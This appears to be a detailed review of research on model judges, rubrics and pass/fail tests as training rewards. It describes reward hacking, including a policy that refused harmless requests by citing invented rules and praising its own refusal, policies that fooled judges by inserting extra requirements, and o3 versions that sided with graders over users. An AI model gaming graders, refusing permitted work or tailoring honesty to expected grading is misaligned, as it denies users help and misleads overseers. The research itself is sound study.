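Some systems judge very hard material well. *QED* (2026) reports that a verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs in research mathematics, and specialists agreed that all 17 were correct. Because 17 is a small sample, the true share of incorrect proofs among those the verifier accepts could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

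A developer can also get more information from a judge by averaging its possible scores, weighted by probability, as Liu and colleagues did for their training rewards. Suppose a judge rates two sales programs from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a 55% probability to 4 and 45% to 5. For the second, it gives 90% to 4 and 10% to 5. If the developer takes only the most likely score, both programs get 4. The weighted averages are 4.45 and 4.10, so the first program ranks higher.

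*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long tasks in coding, medicine and robotics. In one coding example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a correct attempt with a faulty one 100 times. Taking the most likely score on a five-point scale produced 12 correct choices and 88 ties. Breaking the ties at random would bring the total to about 56 correct choices. Using average scores on a 20-point scale produced 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones.

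The improvement was smaller across the whole coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench V2. The finer scale raised the share of correct comparisons from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%, but each extra evaluation helped less than the last because the judge repeated the same mistakes on harder examples. Splitting the question into three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75–76% for any one of them alone.

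Kwok and colleagues then had the judge choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a little over a third of the way to the 92.1% that a perfect judge would have reached. The judge was an older model than GPT-5.5, so this is not self-evaluation. Adding the judge's scores to the answer-key reward also let an eight-billion-parameter model reach the same accuracy in mathematics with about 10% fewer training steps.

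### From proofs to design, strategy and advice

Proofs suit DeepSeek's method unusually well. A reviewer can point to the line that contains an error, a second reviewer can confirm it by rereading that line, and one fatal error is enough to reject the proof. If many careful reviews find no errors, the proof is probably sound.

Even for mathematical proofs, experts' standards are partly a matter of convention. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human labellers were right about 90% of the proofs used for training. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, nearly always because it was too strict, for example about conventional omissions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a step-by-step checker that found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one of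 the valid proofs for assuming that certain numbers were positive, which specialists take for granted.

A verifier can quote a false claim in the two-page sales report, and a meta-verifier can confirm that it is false, much as they can with an error in a proof. But a report with no such faults may still be useless to the shopkeeper. A plan to cut prices may be soundly reasoned and still fail because a competitor cuts prices further, and a page design can be dull even though no single element is wrong. In these cases, failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence of quality than it is for a proof, and a second judge can't settle whether something is a fault if experts disagree about it.

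The labels are also harder to get. In work at Meta on expert writing, Li and colleagues point out that non-experts' preferences can't show that writing is of expert quality. A judge trained on experts' scores would inherit any disagreements among the experts.

Later researchers have tried self-judging on open-ended work, though without reproducing DeepSeek's whole method. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model judging the stories in pairs. They added a criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. When they trained on a single criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality began to fall after about 100 steps.

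Three professional annotators each compared 500 of the trained model's stories with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. Because people did the grading, this is evidence that self-judging can improve creative work. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, so the standard for judging the stories was less settled than it usually is for proofs. People also wrote the criteria, and the judge received no training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to judge fiction more accurately.

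The same method raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric. The researchers derived their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model was trained and tested against the same standard. A higher score therefore shows that the model learned to meet that standard, but not that patients would benefit from following its advice.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) instead turns creative writing into a game of working out a player's identity. The game has a definite answer, so the reward can be checked. Weaker writing tended to attract more votes of suspicion and so received a lower reward. However, the reward is based on identity rather than writing quality, so it is useful only while the two remain linked.

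## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge

Developers usually test a judge on answers that weren't written to fool it. During training, the judge soon faces answers unlike the ones it was tested on.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against learned reward models and used a stronger model as the standard of true quality. According to the summary of their finding in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), true quality rises at first, peaks and then falls as training continues.

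This pattern makes sense if a judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Suppose a policy's sales reports start with a quality of 6 and gain 0.5 from the judge's bias toward confident language. Early training makes the reports clearer, which raises their quality to 7, while the bias adds 1. Later, making the reports sound more confident is easier than making them clearer, so quality drops to 5 while the bias adds 4. The judge's score rises from 6.5 to 8 to 9, even though the reports end up worse than they started.

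Later studies look for this divergence with two judges. The training judge supplies the rewards, and a reference judge grades answers from the same policy at intervals. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. Yang and colleagues point out that a reference judge with a constant bias is still useful, because the bias shifts all its scores equally and can't turn a rise into a fall. The method can fail if the reference judge's errors change along with the policy.

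### A policy that deceived the reference judge

That failure occurred in experiments at Meta that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 examples. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training small policy models for up to 1,200 steps.

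The judges that didn't reason failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but still fell. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that the reference judge had written prevented this.

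With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the results looked much better. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. But when the researchers read about 100 answers from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still gave such answers high scores.

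The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a reasoning judge's comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a reasoning judge's single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
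| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The policy trained on comparisons had learned to insert extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request, which put the opponent's answer at a disadvantage. Anyone who saw only the benchmark would conclude that an eight-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with o3. Liu and colleagues' two Qwen-based policies scored lower on the benchmark, so a deceptive strategy this strong doesn't appear in every run.

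A test on fixed answers did not predict any of this. Before policy training, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's later scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
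| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, rewarded only for matching scores | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose, through deception |
| 8 billion, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose, through deception |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often but led to opposite results. Both reasoned before scoring, but the fourth had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, while the third had only learned to produce the same scores. Judges that imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, produced policies that scored lower with the reference judge.

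One explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitation can also fool the original. If so, the high scores show how similar the two judges were and are weak evidence of the answers' quality. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. They used GPT-4o mini as a weak training judge in some runs and gpt-oss-120b as a strong one in others. They also used three reference judges from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

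Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose a sales report newly gets credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and every reference judge on the panel rejects the 3-point criterion. The exploitation rate is then 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. A criterion counts as exploited only if all the judges reject it, so the measure is more likely to be too low than too high.

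| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged about two-thirds of the new credit to be undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed nearly the same path, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

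On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly denied 6.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all its judgments. The two error figures are easy to mistake for the false-pass rate f, which counts only the criteria that an answer fails, and the false-fail rate n, which counts only those it meets.

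Converting these percentages to error rates requires knowing what share of the criteria the answers really met. If that share was 30%, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 10.3 ÷ 70, or 15%, of the unmet criteria and wrongly denied 6.8 ÷ 30, or 23%, of the met ones. The factor 1 − f − n would then be about 0.63. For gpt-oss-120b, which wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly denied 3.2%, the same calculation gives about 0.82. These figures come from answers that the policy wrote before training, so they don't include any judge mistakes that it later learned to exploit.

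The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had only implied or left out.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

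These shares hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the same mistakes rather than new ones, which suggests that a developer could target these weaknesses in advance.

The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so in the weak-judge runs they didn't indicate that training should stop.

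### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

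The judges without rubrics also scored both policies from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. During training, the answers became 2.8 times as long and their completeness score rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics did little to discourage this. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. A person writing a rubric for the sales report can list the facts it should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant sentence a policy might add. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

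This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The verdicts without rubrics also came from models, which were instructed to score conciseness as one of five qualities and to pay special attention to false claims. Doctors might have objected less to the extra length. Still, the same models' verdicts reversed when the rubric was removed, so a high rubric score was not a reliable sign of a better answer.

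HealthBench might not reveal this failure, even though doctors wrote its criteria. Inclusion criteria carry about 76% of its weight, so an answer can gain points in much the same way.

A stronger judge limited the drop in quality. Overall quality in medicine, judged without rubrics, fell by 0.95 points when gpt-oss-120b was the training judge and by 2.26 points when GPT-4o mini was.

### Cheap judges that trained good policies

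*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compared 12 training judges on medical, legal and financial questions, using three stronger models to grade the resulting policies. Qwen3 8B policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored an average of one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. Gemma's grading cost was 98.8% lower than the reference judges'.

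The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might not do as well. A rule that picks the cheapest judge above a minimum accuracy did worse, averaging 2.7 points below the best. On one version of HealthBench, it was 6.2 points below and delivered less than half of the available improvement. The reference judges were too expensive to use in training, so the study couldn't test how good a policy they would have produced.

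The results on HealthBench's hard questions also include two clear failures:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judges | 8-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion | 1.7-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

LFM2 24B agreed with the reference judges about half the time, so its poor results are unsurprising. The smallest policy trained with it went from writing answers of about 800 tokens to answers of about one.

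The last row is harder to explain. Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges nearly as often as Gemma did, but when it judged its own answers in training, its score fell by half. Self-evaluation alone may not explain the drop, because the two smaller policies also got worse with Qwen3 8B as their judge. The problem may have been the judge itself or the way it was set up. In an earlier screening test, it failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, which might have contributed, but Plesner and colleagues describe the cause as unresolved.

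The collapse shows that self-judging can fail badly even when a judge's measured agreement looks adequate. But other models have improved by judging themselves, including Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics in experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues, so the collapse doesn't show that self-judging usually fails.

### Why the studies reached different results

The strength of the judges explains part of the difference. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, while several of the cheap judges in the September study are much newer, and a low price no longer implies a weak judge. But strength can't explain all of the difference, because gpt-oss-120b appears in all three studies. It was the strong judge that kept exploitation steady at Scale AI, and it was a reasonably successful training judge for Plesner and colleagues. Yet Meta's policy deceived it when it was the reference judge.

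The length of training matters at least as much. Plesner and colleagues trained their medical policies for about 100 steps (96,000 answers) and their legal and financial policies for about half as many steps. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about a million answers, and the weak judge's policy didn't reach its HealthBench peak until roughly 400,000. Meta's policies took 700 to 1,000 steps to learn the strategy that fooled the reference judge. A study that stops after 100 steps could miss both failures.

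Wang and colleagues tested the timing of hacking in a more controlled way. In each run, they planted one systematic error in the rewards by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a certain feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, for a total of eight runs. Hacking began at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, and never appeared in two runs. If all eight runs had stopped at step 100, six would have shown no hacking.

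The policy learned to exploit a planted error sooner when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. When the feature appeared mostly in bad answers, the loss in quality offset some of the bonus, and hacking started late. Late hacking could still lower scores substantially. A policy trained on HealthBench without a planted error scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training, while one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

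The studies also differ in how much their evaluators had in common with the training judge. In the Meta study, the training judge learned from the reference judge, so they shared weaknesses. The September study used reference judges from three developers, but two of them, Google and OpenAI, had also made some of the training judges. The reference judges graded questions the policy had not trained on, but the rubrics came from the same collections as the training rubrics. If those collections give too little weight to padding or errors, the final scores would too. Answers to the legal and financial questions grew from around 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000 limit, and in some runs nearly all were cut off. Plesner and colleagues can't tell how much of the added length was useful, and they didn't test specifically for reward hacking.

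The three sets of results are therefore compatible. Over a short run, training with a cheap but competent judge can produce most of the improvement that a rubric can measure. The evidence doesn't support using the same judge for a run ten times as long, or relying on the rubric score to show when quality has begun to fall.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues, most of them also at Scale AI, tried to make longer runs safer without paying for a better judge. They first confirmed the problem with Qwen3-8B as the policy, GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, when the training judge's score had climbed to 72%. On a set of research questions, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

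Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a different random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to one question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

The method is meant to make narrow tricks less dependable. Suppose two sales reports each lead their group's average by 4 points. The first owes its whole lead to one criterion, such as having a neat summary, and the second gains 1 point from each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both reports lead by 2 points on average. But the first report's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. In general, if a fraction f of the criteria is removed at random,

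variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of the squared contributions

This gives a standard deviation of 2 points for the first report and 1 for the second. The reward for relying on one criterion is noisier, which should slow the policy's progress toward such tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

| Questions and method | Highest reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
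|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Research, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Research, half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

These results are for the eight-billion-parameter policy. Across all the sizes tested, the largest gains in the late average were 3 points in medicine and 7 in research. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so the main benefit came afterwards, when quality still fell, but more slowly. On the research questions, the score at step 600 was 16.4 points below its peak with half the criteria removed and 21.5 points below with the full rubric.

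Removing 60% of the medicine criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, probably because too few were left to represent quality. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse than using the ordinary rubric. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

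Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. It may stop a policy from relying on one easy criterion, but if the rubric as a whole rewards extra content, most random subsets of its criteria will too.

### Models that side with their grader

These failures all involve what a policy does to get a high score. Training may also teach a policy to think about the score, which *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) treats as a separate issue. The program in the boat-racing game hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A language model, by contrast, might consider writing code that only appears to pass a test, conclude that a grader would notice, and solve the task properly. It hasn't hacked anything, but it behaves well because of the grade, which researchers call reward-seeking.

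*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a user asked a version of a model from late in its training for a random odd number. The input also contained what looked like stray data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

A model doesn't always write down such reasoning, and it may distrust claims about graders that appear in a prompt. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed by training it further on invented papers, news articles and textbook passages, written as if some claim about its grader were true.

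Changing one belief isn't enough. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. If a model learns that its grader likes comprehensions and starts to use them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers separated these explanations by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wanted loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Then

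grader gap = comprehension rate in the first copy − comprehension rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and the leadership has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of o3 saved during one run of reinforcement learning, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, even against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed small throughout. Training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

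The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The early version behaved similarly whatever it believed about the grader, but the late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

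There is reasonable evidence that the gap measures what it should. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. Another version, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained for the same purpose, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to hack its rewards less thoroughly.

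This finding complicates the case for better judges. A more accurate judge leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, but a reward-seeking model may behave well only where it expects to be graded. Likewise, a model that earns rewards for honest reports on its own work, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did, might learn to admit only the faults it expects the verifier to find. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this possibility. Replacing the judge with an outside test wouldn't necessarily help either, because the invented documents described graders for verifiable rewards, and a model can try to please those too.

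The o3 result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

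### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

One possible reason for such differences is the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A rough count shows why this is plausible. Suppose training reinforces 10,000 successful answers. If they all come from one kind of task, where the judge rewards a closing summary, the habit of adding a summary can be reinforced 10,000 times. Working out what the judge rewards and then providing it can't be reinforced more often than that, and it takes more effort. If the same 10,000 answers are spread over 100 kinds of task, each with a judge that rewards something different, each narrow habit is reinforced about 100 times, but working out what the judge rewards can still be reinforced 10,000 times.

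In the mathematical model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability increases the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Real training may not behave like such a simple model. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Measurements like these could test the hypothesis on real training runs.

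Developers can't easily respond by narrowing the training, because they vary the tasks so that a model's skills carry over to new ones. Model judges also let developers train on far more kinds of work, including writing and advice that no test can score. If the hypothesis is right, this variety increases the pressure toward reward-seeking even when each judge is accurate on its own task.

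## How reliable pass/fail tests are

Researchers found most of the judges' mistakes described so far by comparing verdicts with test results or an answer key. But tests also have defects, and a policy can learn from those defects.

A unit test for the sales program could reject good work by requiring a function called "find_days" when the request never mentions that name. It could accept bad work, such as a program that handles the test's records but crashes if the shop closes for a day. It could also measure everything it checks correctly but miss something else the owner needs, such as code that another programmer can maintain. A developer can fix the name requirement and add the missing case, but nobody has a short program that measures how maintainable code is.

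### Good work that fails

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard measure of how well models fix bugs in real software. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests that check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems for unfair tests.

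Many unfair tests remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

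The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 problems.

One of the tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. If a developer used this test in GRPO training and only one of eight working fixes happened to use the right name, that fix would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38. This would teach the policy to use that name but nothing about how to fix software.

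A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter from a later release of the software, and GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter in its written reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation.

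METR (2026) found far fewer false fails. It had project maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, review 31 fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid fix on only one problem. The sample is small, and the two findings measure different things, because a fix can fail an unfair test and also be wrong.

### Bad work that passes

False passes were much more common in METR's study. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would therefore score 50%.

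Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or didn't fix the fault, which makes them false passes in the ordinary sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests didn't check for.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The models also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor usually would. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so human review is a noisy standard too.

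### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In mathematics, a pass/fail reward usually depends only on the final answer. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is correct, so it earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces every token of the response, including those that cross out the sixes. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3.

How often this happens depends on how easily a bad method can reach the right answer. Let s be the share of attempts that reason soundly and always succeed, and let g be the chance that an unsound attempt succeeds anyway. Then

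share of rewarded answers with sound reasoning = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × g)

If 20% of attempts are sound and the rest are random guesses among four options, g is 0.25 and only half of the rewarded answers contain sound reasoning. On the AIME, where an answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right one time in 1,000, so the share with sound reasoning rises to 99.6%. Real shortcuts do better than random guesses, so the true share on such contests is probably lower.

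Varied questions help expose faulty methods, because a method like crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for nearly all fractions. A developer can also have a judge read the reasoning, as DeepSeek did for proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2, but then the judge's errors affect the reward.

### Grading whether a maintainer would accept the work

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure what ordinary tests leave out. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set criteria for a change they would accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the grading:

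| What the benchmark checks | How | Does a model take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The change does what the task asks | Runs hidden tests | No, except on open-ended tasks, where a model adapts the tests to the names used in the solution |
| Existing features still work, and the code builds and meets style rules | Runs the project's own commands | No |
| The new tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | No |
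| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and length | Sometimes |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | Reads the change against written instructions | Yes, a model gives the score |

The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

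In one task, a model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program printed the right text, so a test of its output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had listed this flaw as a reason to reject the code.

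Each author looked for weak criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writing an unusual but valid one to see whether it failed. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false passes and false failures.

The October version is harder. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks have 43% more blockers, and many concern things a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

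| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November. This is an average score, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes.

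The stricter criteria separate models that had looked nearly equal. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the earlier version and is about 28 behind on the new one. Outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria are fair, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from memorising them. The research group Epoch AI labels the earlier version "Not enough info" on its page about *FrontierCode 1.1*.

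Even the code that maintainers had accepted needed correcting. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, and during one automated audit an agent found a security hole in a project's original change.

### Instructions that a program can check

A test that makes no errors can still be a poor reward if it measures too little. Developers often train models to follow instructions by giving them requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of digits. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used three model judges to rate how well current models answered such requests, ignoring whether they obeyed the rules. Models that obeyed more rules tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for an explanation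 with no added rule. When told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

Training on the check made this worse. Across five versions of small models, the share of rules obeyed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points, on requests where the models had already obeyed the rules before training.

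Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. By Bayes' rule, for a given request and rule,

P(answer | request, rule) ∝ P(rule met | answer, request) × P(answer | request)

The check covers only the first factor on the right. The second is the chance that the model would have given this answer to the request alone, and "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation.

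The researchers added a bonus for answers to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned a high enough likelihood. When they simply rewarded likelihood, one model wrote long, repetitive text that was easy to predict, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. They set a range for each request instead. The lower limit was the likelihood of the original model's answer with the rule, and the upper limit was the likelihood of its answer without the rule. An answer that passed the check and fell within the range got a bonus of 0.1, while an answer above the range got no reward. With this method, the models kept their quality, averaging 4.6, but they obeyed 34.6% of the rules, which meant losing more than half of the gain in obedience.

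The researchers also tried giving the 0.1 bonus to passing answers that a model judge scored above its average. In every version, the main reward still came from the check.

| Model and source of the bonus | Rules obeyed | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, likelihood | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, original model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
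| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, likelihood | 43.3% | 4.95 |
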